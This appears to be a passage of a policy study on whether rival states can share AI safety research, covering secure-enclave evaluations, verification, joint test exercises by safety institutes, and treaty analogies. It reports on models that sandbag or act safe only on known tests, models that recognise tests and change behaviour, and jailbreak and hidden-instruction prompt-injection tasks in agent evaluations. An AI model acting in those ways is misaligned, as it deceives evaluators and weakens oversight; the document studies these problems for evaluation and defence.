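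The risks are harder to judge for the second group, building trustworthy systems, because Bucknall and colleagues did not assess most of it. In this group, the Singapore Consensus lists resistance to harmful distillation as a research problem. Distillation is the training of one model to imitate another, and it lets a developer copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. Solving the problem would help a company in the lead and hurt one trying to catch up. Experts can therefore agree that a problem deserves research even when their governments have strong reasons not to share the solution.

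The contributors compare shared safety research with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but exchange information about accidents. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two companies learned to share while already working under aviation authorities that can ground an aircraft.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, goes further. It describes shared incident reporting and hardware that lets a state prove it is keeping a commitment as mutual interests. It also claims that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often comes "at little to no competitive cost". It doesn't measure that cost, and other parts of the text give reasons to doubt that the cost is always small.

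### Safety research that improves capabilities

Sceptics of sharing can point out that some of the best-known safety research also made AI more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Bucknall and colleagues mention it as a safety technique that also improves performance. If the United States had taught the technique to a rival as a pure safety measure, it would also have helped that rival build more useful chatbots.

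The objection is even stronger for agents, the AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, worries about reliability and security are among the main barriers to their adoption, so progress on them is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Sharing that progress would help a rival's companies and, presumably, its army. The Singapore Consensus also expresses caution about scalable oversight, which uses weaker AI systems or several competing ones to supervise a stronger one. Developers could use it to keep a dangerous system in check, or to build systems too capable for humans to monitor reliably.

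The reply is that this varies by area. A common form for incident reports does not make any model more capable, and some safety work removes abilities. For example, developers can filter material about weapons out of a model's training data, which the second edition describes as currently the hardest safeguard to remove once the weights are published. Every government has an interest in this safeguard, because anyone can download a model with published weights.

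The reply is enough to support premise 1, but it also narrows what the premise establishes. The research that rivals can most easily share helps them check and describe AI systems, while much of the research that would make those systems behave better also makes them more useful. A state might decide to share the second kind anyway. Permissive action links arguably gave Moscow a military benefit by making it safer to keep its weapons ready for use, and Washington still thought the exchange worthwhile. Whether a government would reason the same way about AI depends on how its fear of an accident compares with its fear of its rival.

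### A secret test on a secret model

Evaluations would be easier for rival states to share if neither side had to reveal its secrets. At present, the owner of a model won't hand over the weights, and the tester doesn't want to send its questions to the owner's servers because they could end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more worrying possibility, that an owner who knew the questions could train the model to underperform on those tasks or to behave safely only on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most earlier proposals protected the owner's model but left the tester's questions exposed.

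A secure enclave can protect both. It is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company running the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a "hash", a kind of fingerprint of the software it is running, using a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer put in the chip. If anyone changes a line of the software, the hash changes.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure built on such enclaves. Rivals might use it if, for example, a Chinese institute had 200 secret questions about cyberattacks and an American company had a secret model.

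1. The two sides agree what result the machine will release, and to whom.
2. One of them rents the machine and starts the enclave.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprint of software that it has already inspected. If the two differ, it sends nothing.
4. The company uploads its encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The institute uploads its encrypted questions and its grading program.
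5. Each side reads the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but a tool then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave puts the questions to the model and grades the answers.
7. The agreed result comes out, and the enclave shuts down and destroys its temporary keys.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) contains a similar protocol, in which a single combined result is all that leaves the enclave.

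Parts of this already work. In 2024 Britain's safety institute and Anthropic took part in a small trial that ran five rows of test data on GPT-2, an old model whose weights anyone can download, so the trial protected nothing of value. The trial that Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026 used real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, whose weights it has never published. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions that no model had seen before, on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's safety institute ran its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore's local context. A government body has therefore tested a foreign company's model without having to give the company its questions or receive the model's weights. This is better evidence for premise 1 than the expert rankings, even though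 Singapore and Google are hardly rivals.

### What each side must still trust

An enclave reduces the number of people the parties have to trust. Both sides must still trust the chip's manufacturer to have kept the keys safe and to be honest about what the code in the chip's lowest layers does, since outsiders can't inspect it. They must also trust the manufacturer and the company running the computer not to conspire against them.

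The 2026 trial relied heavily on that second assumption. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, so the model's owner also ran the computer. Google's services also signed and checked the fingerprints. The engineers could not replace all of Google's proprietary code with open software, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list. Trask and colleagues disclose these limitations and plan to improve on them.

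An institute on good terms with Google can accept these conditions, but a Chinese ministry probably couldn't. The trial used Intel and Nvidia hardware, so the ministry would have to trust three American companies to guard its questions about cyberattacks. An American company would be just as reluctant to send its weights to a Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that the problem is nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but that today's hardware may not be secure enough for use between states.

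The tester also needs to know that it has tested the model the company sells, because the company could upload a safer version for the test and sell the dangerous one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes running both the test and the public service in secure hardware enclaves and comparing the fingerprints of the weights and code. This would work, but the company's whole service would then need secure hardware, rather than just one test machine.

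Whoever starts the enclave keeps only the power to turn it off. This is a very mild form of control, since the host can stop a test but can't read the secrets or change the score. Size is a bigger obstacle, because the trial used a single Nvidia chip, while the largest models need many machines that would all have to exchange encrypted data. The encryption itself slows the computing by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, and these would surely take longer between two governments that distrust each other.

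### How much a result gives away

No enclave can protect the information in the result it releases, so the parties have to decide how much information to release. They can measure this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A result with N possible values reveals at most log₂ N bits.

Suppose the enclave marks each of the institute's 200 answers right or wrong. Reporting only pass or fail reveals at most 1 bit. The number of right answers can be anything from 0 to 200, so reporting it reveals at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits.

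| What leaves the enclave | Possible values | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Full score | 201 | about 7.7 bits |
| Separate scores for four topics of 50 questions | 51⁴, or about 6.8 million | about 22.7 bits |
| Right or wrong for each question | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

These are upper limits. If everyone is already 95% sure the model will pass, a pass-or-fail result reveals only about 0.3 bits of information on average.

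The limits are most useful when somebody cheats. If the institute hid code in its grading program to copy pieces of the weights into the score, each run would reveal at most 7.7 bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 trillion bits, so stealing it would take about a trillion runs. This holds only if no information leaks in other ways, such as through the time each answer takes. The parties also have to limit the number of runs, because fifty pass-or-fail results can reveal up to 50 bits, and an institute that could submit its questions one at a time would learn the mark for each.

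The number of bits a result reveals doesn't measure how much the result matters, though. Whether a model can break into a power company is one bit, but it may be the fact a government most wants to hide. The government might refuse such a test even though an enclave could run it without leaking anything else.

Secrecy also makes a test less useful when only a pass or fail is disclosed. If the pass mark is 100, a model that scores 99 and one that scores 3 get the same result. A model that gets such questions right half the time will usually score between 86 and 114, so it has about an even chance of passing. Disclosing the full score would show how close the model was to the pass mark while revealing fewer than 7 extra bits of information, which seems worthwhile.

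Even the full score leaves out information that the tester and the company need. A tester who can't read the model's answers won't notice if the grading program marked good ones wrong. Nor will they see signs that the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it, as the 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that some frontier models have begun to do. The company can't repair a safeguard if it knows only that the model scored 131. In the 2026 trial, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and assessed them themselves. Partners will usually want that much access, but rivals could start with scores by topic and release a few full answers only when both sides agree.

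### Models that nobody declares

A secret test covers only the model that its owner submits, but an agreement between rivals would also have to deal with models that owners don't disclose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the declared uses of large computing clusters follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so the checks would not apply to small companies and universities.

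One proposal for verifying compliance has six layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, which either intercept data passing between chips or measure things like power use. A cluster that draws more electricity than its declared work requires is probably doing something else. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer, when complete, is meant to verify compliance on its own, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

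The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, because whistleblowers and spies need no new technology. How well they work is uncertain and depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews, expect that states could get around the layers based on chips and devices until there has been substantial research and development. Those layers also need equipment that both sides have vetted and small computing clusters that both can physically guard, so neither government could supply them alone. Bucknall and colleagues consider this area among the easiest for rivals to share, but most of the technical work has yet to be done.

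## What joint work on AI safety has produced

Premise 2 is that joint technical work yields results that matter. Sorting what governments have produced into five levels, based on how far it goes, helps test this premise.

1. *Shared terms.* The participants mean the same thing by words such as "refusal" or "incident".
2. *Shared methods.* They test in the same way, so that their scores are comparable.
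3. *Reproduced results.* One institute repeats another's test and gets the same answer, or finds out why it didn't.
4. *Joint access to unreleased models.* Testers from more than one country examine a model while its developer can still change it.
5. *Changed release decisions.* The developer delays a model, restricts it or repairs it because of what the testers found.

The first three levels require only willing testers and a model that anyone can download. Level 4 also requires the developer's consent, and level 5 requires someone other than the testers to change what they do. A project can skip levels. For example, two institutes could jointly examine an unreleased model using methods that don't match.

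The table covers the main outputs up to late 2026. Most come from NAAIMES, the network of safety institutes. The exceptions are two British and American tests and the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

| Output | Date | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 4 |
| Pilot exercise on one model | November 2024 | 3 |
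| Exercise in ten languages | February 2025 | 2, with some repeated tests |
| Exercise on AI agents | July 2025 | 2, with some repeated tests |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | February 2026 | 1 |
| Guidance on automated evaluation | July 2026 | 2 |

### The network

NAAIMES began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although the network has twice tested models in Mandarin. The network's record is therefore evidence about cooperation among partners, but only weak evidence about what rivals could do together.

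The members met in San Diego in December 2025, gave the network its present name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice.

### One model, three scores

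In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, to learn how to test together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that the institutes already suspected two of the three tests were too easy to tell good models apart.

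One of the easy tests, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. The American institute measured 96.4% correct answers and Singapore 89.9%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they let the model write. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

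On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer, the scores were 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. The Americans had let the model reason step by step and had spent longer refining the instructions they gave it. A government that asked how well the model avoids inventing answers could have received any of the three scores, each correct for its own set-up.

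The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English, but the test's worked examples were all in English, which may explain some of the gap.

### Ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which addressed the language problem. Singapore led tests of two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to get the models to help with violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, or to override their safeguards altogether (a "jailbreak"). A third AI model graded the answers, and human speakers of each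 language then graded them again.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. The gap was widest for jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

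The most useful finding was that the AI grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In a typical disagreement, the model gave a warning, then supplied the harmful information anyway, and the AI grader rated the answer safe because of the warning. An institute that relied on automatic grades would probably have thought the models safer than they were.

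The institutes also couldn't always agree on what counts as harm. Some prompts tested whether a model would help someone infringe a copyright, and one involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian testers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. No common method can settle that disagreement, because the right answer depends on which country's law applies.

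Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on slightly different computing set-ups, which is a step towards level 3. But the main figures come from a single run in each language.

### Agents

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, dealt with agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercise's two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cyberattacks.

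Singapore led the first part, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third kind of request was innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not cause real harm.

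One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other passed 23%. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused or mishandled a harmless task. In English, the agents mishandled about 30% of the harmless tasks.

Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team read the transcripts and found that this was because the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and often started harmful tasks but failed to finish them. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. An institute without Farsi speakers would probably have missed this, so the finding is a good example of what cooperation added.

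AI graders did worse here than in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The human testers also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The stronger model's pass rate in English, the baseline, is 57.1% in the report's Canadian chapter and 60% in its French chapter, perhaps because the two teams treated unclear cases differently.

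Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The British, Australian and EU testers ran two models on 119 hacking challenges from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. They gave the models ten attempts at each challenge and varied the settings to see which affected the score. The choice of collection affected it most. Taking away a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), added almost no successes.

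They also found faults in the challenges. The instructions for one told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On Intercode, a search of the records found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Premise 2 depends on results like this, because anyone who used these collections may have underestimated what models can do.

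According to the report's statistical analysis, Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random and Model F did not, but the summary of findings reverses the two models.

### Who could repeat the tests

A result is stronger evidence when other institutes have reproduced it than when they have only signed it, so it matters which institutes ran the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews each member's documented role in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The paper found no record of Kenya or Canada running the models in any of the exercises.

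Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the exercise on agents and translated and graded answers in Kiswahili, but Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, isn't a member, so it had no institute in the exercise. Adan and colleagues note that the documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative. Canada's presence in this group suggests that money isn't the whole explanation.

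The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used a version of Cybench that its institute had prepared. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after the third. In the sixteen months after July 2025, the network produced guidance on how to test but no new joint test results.

### When 8% and 12% agree

Suppose two institutes each give the same model 200 hacking tasks. One counts 16 successes (8%) and the other counts 24 (12%). A minister might conclude that one of the institutes is careless or is protecting the company that made the model.

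The first thing to check is how large a gap chance alone would produce. The usual measure is the standard error of the difference, where p is each success rate and n the number of tasks:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.08 × 0.92/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200) ≈ 0.03

The gap of 4 percentage points is about 1.3 times the standard error of about 3 points. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat a difference as real, so the two results do not conflict. If the model's true success rates under the two set-ups differed by 4 points, the institutes would need about 880 tasks each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

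The same arithmetic applies to the pilot. Singapore and the United States were 6.5 points apart on a test with more than 1,300 questions, where the standard error of the difference is about 1 point. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the teams were right to look for a fault. After the repair, Britain was still 1.6 points below the United States, but that is about two standard errors and too small to be a concern.

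The formula treats the two sets of tasks as separate samples. If both institutes used the same 200 tasks, they can learn more by comparing results task by task than by comparing totals. If the first institute's 16 successes are all among the second's 24, the results differ on eight tasks, all of them successes only in the second institute's tests. With equivalent set-ups, this would be as unlikely as eight coin tosses all landing the same way up, a chance of less than 1 in 100, so the set-ups probably differ. But if only 8 successes overlap, 8 tasks succeeded only in the first institute's tests and 16 only in the second's, a split that could easily arise by chance. The totals are 8% and 12% in both cases, so the institutes can tell the cases apart only if they record and exchange the result of each task.

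This is why common methods matter even without a common authority. An international regulator could declare one of the institutes right. Without a regulator, the only way to end the dispute is to trace the difference to its source, as the pilot teams did. Suppose two governments both clear any model below 10%. On the results above, one would clear the model and the other would block it, and each might accuse the other of bad faith. If they shared methods, they would see that the tests are too imprecise to distinguish the two results, and would run more tasks. They could still set different limits afterwards, but they would then be disagreeing about how much risk to accept.

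### What the guidance settles

The network's first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers existing tests that a computer, often another AI model, can grade.

Much of the guidance addresses problems that came up in the exercises. Evaluators should decide in advance what they want to measure and why. They should grade every model by the same criteria, but may give models different instructions to find the best each can do. By that rule, all three SQuAD2.0 scores are legitimate if each institute states its purpose. Evaluators should also check AI graders against human ones on a sample of answers, keep full records and report standard errors.

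In its most specific rule, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to refine the instructions and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. An evaluator who uses the same questions for both will get an inflated score. However, a smaller final test gives a less precise score. An institute with 200 tasks would keep only about 50 for the final test, which would double the standard error in the example above to 6 points. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more.

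It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, or studies of how much a model helps a human with a dangerous task. Yet these are the tests that would inform the Paris signatories about misuse and loss of control, the risks they said they cared about most. Evaluators also still don't know which steps to do first when they have little money, or how to detect that a model has recognised a test when its output doesn't mention it.

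The network also excluded the interpretation of results. That probably made agreement easier, because calling a score too high is close to telling a government what to do. A more ordinary explanation for the narrow scope is that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further work, with particular attention to agents.

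Individual members have published their own views on some of the gaps. Canada's institute argues for being open about methods but withholding dangerous test material. The repository planned in Paris will also need to make this distinction. The guidance is level 2 progress only on paper until evaluators in different countries follow it and their scores become easier to compare.

### New names

The network dropped "safety" from its name after its two most influential institutes had done the same. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with instructions to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It has since changed its name again,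 and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

A new name alone doesn't show that anything else changed. The exercise on agents appeared a month after the first American renaming, without American participation. The timing fits a political explanation but doesn't prove one. In a note on the network's work, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there as well as for good measurement science. A purely scientific body would not normally advocate for a country's interests.

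But the Americans stayed. They hosted the San Diego meeting at which the network changed its name, and the July 2026 guidance builds openly on a NIST draft. An administration hostile to global regulation can support "measurement", and dropping "safety" from the name may have kept the United States involved. If so, little was lost, because the institutes kept their expertise. Britain's renamed institute, for example, led the work on cyberattacks.

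The American institute also kept testing for dangerous abilities, but outside the network. It developed DualChem with the company Scale AI, which tested about 30 frontier models on it. DualChem is a secret set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Keeping this work outside the network fits Stanley Hoffmann's prediction that states won't share what affects their security. National politics seems to have affected which subjects the institutes share, and with whom, more than whether they do technical work.

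### An assessment without rules

The International AI Safety Report keeps fact-finding separate from rule-making more strictly than any other government initiative on AI. Governments commissioned it after the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel. The report assesses what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations and does not require governments to act.

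One of their findings is that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. One government could read this as a reason to make such tests compulsory, and another as evidence that companies are handling the problem well without a law. Both can accept the finding, which is why governments with opposite views on regulation can support the same report.

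China backed the report's second edition, but the United States, which had backed the first, did not, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. Avoiding every question of authority was therefore not enough to keep the leading AI power's support. The report belongs at the first of the five levels because it gives governments a common vocabulary and a common summary of the evidence but contains no tests of its own. This still helps, because a negotiation goes faster if nobody has to argue first about whether a risk exists.

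### Access to unreleased models

The British and American institutes both tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They examined its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) rightly puts "joint" in inverted commas, since the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". For biology, only the American results are public. The two governments had access to the same unreleased model and pooled their findings, which is level 4, but because they divided up the work, neither fully checked the other's.

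This was possible because Anthropic agreed to it. Britain has no law that obliges a developer to submit a model before release. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, noted that the British government already seemed to be moving away from such a duty and that the American institute's future was in doubt. The European Union is the main exception among the network's members, because its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them.

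Companies therefore choose whom to admit, when, and for how long, and they have mostly chosen institutes in the countries that matter most to them. The network's exercises relied mainly on models that anyone can download. Members without their own arrangement with a developer depend on what other members share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) makes a tentative proposal for addressing this problem. The secure testing methods that Google, AVERI and Singapore's institute tried in 2026 could make companies more willing to admit foreign testers, but each company would still decide whether to admit them.

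Outside evaluators may get more access, since key AI companies have committed to letting them into their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). As the title suggests, access alone is not enough. An evaluator whom the company can send away at any time has a reason to soften criticism.

### Has a joint finding changed a release?

Anthropic received the two institutes' findings before it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the findings could have changed the release. There is no public sign that they did. That may only be because the model posed no serious danger, in which case releasing it was the right response to the tests.

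The network's three exercises were designed to improve testing methods and mostly used models that were already public, so they could hardly have changed a release. In its contribution to the Seoul meeting, France's institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision their work will inform and which result would change the next step. By that standard, the exercises succeeded in informing decisions about testing, since the guidance includes lessons from them, but no developer was waiting for the results to make a decision.

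National institutes have come closer to level 5 on their own. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have taken control of the user's session by combining the flaws with another trick that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

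These cases show that government testers can find flaws that a capable company has missed, and that the company will act on them. They are weaker evidence for cooperation between governments, because each institute dealt with OpenAI directly and could probably have found the same flaws without the other. So far, cooperation has helped mainly by improving the tests themselves. For example, the pilot teams found the fault in Singapore's scores, and Canadian testers noticed that an agent seemed safe in Farsi mostly because it performed poorly in that language.

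## Who decides about a shared facility

When the American and Singaporean institutes got different scores for the same model, they could trace the difference without anyone ruling on it. Sharing a machine is harder, because two partners may want it on the same night and only one can have it. Premise 3 is that states can nevertheless run shared facilities while their larger claims stay unresolved. Negotiators tried this with a reservation clause in Antarctica, a division of authority on the International Space Station, and an interim rule in Intelsat.

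### Antarctica: claims on ice

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. Other countries recognised none of these claims. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), the United States and Russia maintain a "basis of claim", which means they might claim territory later.

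Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961), which twelve states signed on 1 December 1959, protects all of these positions at once. Under its first paragraph, a state that joins does not give up a claim, a basis for a future claim, or its refusal to recognise anyone else's. Under the second, nothing that anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

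The second paragraph did more for science. Mitrany expected whoever did the work to gain authority, and before 1959 states put up huts and even post offices to strengthen their claims. Under the freeze, such activity could no longer strengthen a claim in law. The Soviet Union could keep its Vostok station in the sector that Australia claims, and Australia could tolerate it without weakening its own claim. Russian, French and American scientists later used ice from Vostok to reconstruct 420,000 years of climate. British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 from measurements at Halley, a station in a sector that Argentina also claims. The parties also promised to exchange plans, staff and results as far as practicable, and every state with a vote may inspect any station at any time.

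Two of the questions the negotiators left open arose again later. One was jurisdiction over people. Under Article VIII of the Antarctic Treaty, inspectors, exchanged scientists and their staff are subject only to their own country's jurisdiction. For everyone else, the parties reserved their positions and promised to consult if a dispute arose. In 2000 Rodney Marks, an Australian astrophysicist, died of methanol poisoning at the American station at the South Pole. His body was taken to New Zealand, where police investigated and complained that American organisations were slow to share information. The coroner never established how Marks came to swallow the methanol.

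The other question was minerals, which the treaty does not mention. Interest in Antarctic oil grew in the 1970s, and Article IV offered no way to handle it, because a state that issues a drilling licence is acting as the owner. The parties negotiated a mining convention for most of the 1980s and adopted it in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify it and it never took effect. In 1991 the parties banned mining instead. Any voting state can call for a review of the ban from 2048. A ban was easier to agree on than a licensing system because it did not require deciding who owned the territory. States with unresolved claims can agree to rule out an activity much more easily than they can agree on who may permit it.

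The Antarctic Treaty's voting rule left the poorest countries with less influence. The twelve founders have a permanent vote, but a state that joins later can vote only while it does "substantial scientific research activity", such as running a station or sending an expedition. About half of the parties have a vote today. In the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations against what it saw as a rich countries' club, but the rule did not change.

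The treaty survived the dispute over minerals, which is stronger evidence for premise 3 than thirty calm years would be. But it is weak evidence about shared facilities, because the parties mostly don't share any. Each country builds, pays for and runs its own stations, and decides who stays in them.

### The space station: one machine, several owners

The space station is a single machine, and a leak in one module endangers everyone aboard. *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) describes the negotiators' dilemma over whether to treat the station as a single object. They chose to treat it as a set of components with different owners.

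Under Article 5 of the 1998 International Space Station agreement, each partner registers the components it provides and keeps "jurisdiction and control" over them and over its own nationals anywhere on board. Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the text. The European states count as one partner, alongside Canada, Japan, Russia and the United States.

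Other articles extend this division to patents and criminal cases. If an American invents something in the Japanese laboratory, patent law treats the invention as made in Japan. If a crew member injures a colleague from another country, the suspect's own state has the first right to prosecute. The victim's state may prosecute instead if the suspect's state agrees, or if the suspect's state gives no assurance within 90 days of their consultation that it will send the case to its prosecutors.

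Dividing the station among the partners doesn't settle every question, so they also agreed on who decides matters affecting the whole. The *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), between NASA and the Russian space agency, describes the procedure. A board of all the partners tries to reach consensus on how to run the station. If it can't do so in time, the chair, who always comes from NASA, decides. A partner that objects may ask for consultations and meanwhile decline to carry out the decision on its own components. The chair can't decide political matters, such as whether a non-partner may use the station, so the partners can only consult each other about those.

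The partners tested these rules in 2001, when Russia wanted to fly Dennis Tito, an American businessman who was paying for the trip. The Multilateral Coordination Board (2001), which NASA chairs, recorded objections from Europe, Canada, Japan and the United States, which thought that Tito had too little training, that the crew would be too busy to look after him, and that Russia had not dealt with the legal questions. On 24 April, four days before launch, all the partners agreed to let him go. In return, Russia and Tito accepted limits on his access to the non-Russian components, and the partners promised to write common criteria for selecting crews.

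The decision was supposed to need agreement and was formally unanimous, but Russia in effect settled it because it owned the rocket and the modules where Tito would stay. The other partners could do little more than keep him out of their own modules.

The same goes for the terms of use. Japan and Europe each keep only 51% of the user space in their own laboratories. NASA gets 46.7% and Canada 2.3% in exchange for the power and other services that keep the laboratories working. Russia supplies its own services and keeps all of its space. Canada also accepted a duty that no other partner did. If it withdraws, it must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian components, including the robotic arm, and must hand over spare parts and drawings on request. It would receive compensation for any components it transferred.

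The agreement has rules for leaving the station but none for closing it. Atalayar's *Trump and Putin agree to end the International Space Station* reported in August 2025 that the two presidents had approved a plan by their space agencies to bring the station down in 2030, without Europe taking part in the decision. Atalayar is a small outlet, and NASA had planned for that date for some years, but the description is believable because the station depends on Russian engines to hold its orbit and on American management. Either country could end the project, and Europe could not save it. That mutual dependence has also kept the two main partners talking. NASA's *Multilateral Coordination Board Joint Statement* (2022) shows that the Russian agency was taking part in the board five months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

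### Intelsat: votes for money

In 1964 only the United States could build and launch a commercial communications satellite. It wanted partners, partly because an international telephone call needs equipment at both ends. European governments wanted a say and a chance for their own industries to catch up. Neither side wanted to wait for a full settlement, so they signed an interim agreement that August.

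Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), each member had a percentage quota that set its share of the costs, its share of the satellites and its number of votes. The United States had 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. The estimated cost for the interim period was $200 million, so the American share was $122 million. Comsat, a private American company, held the American quota. According to the company's own history (COMSAT, 1978), its mandate to build a global system with other countries came from a 1962 American law.

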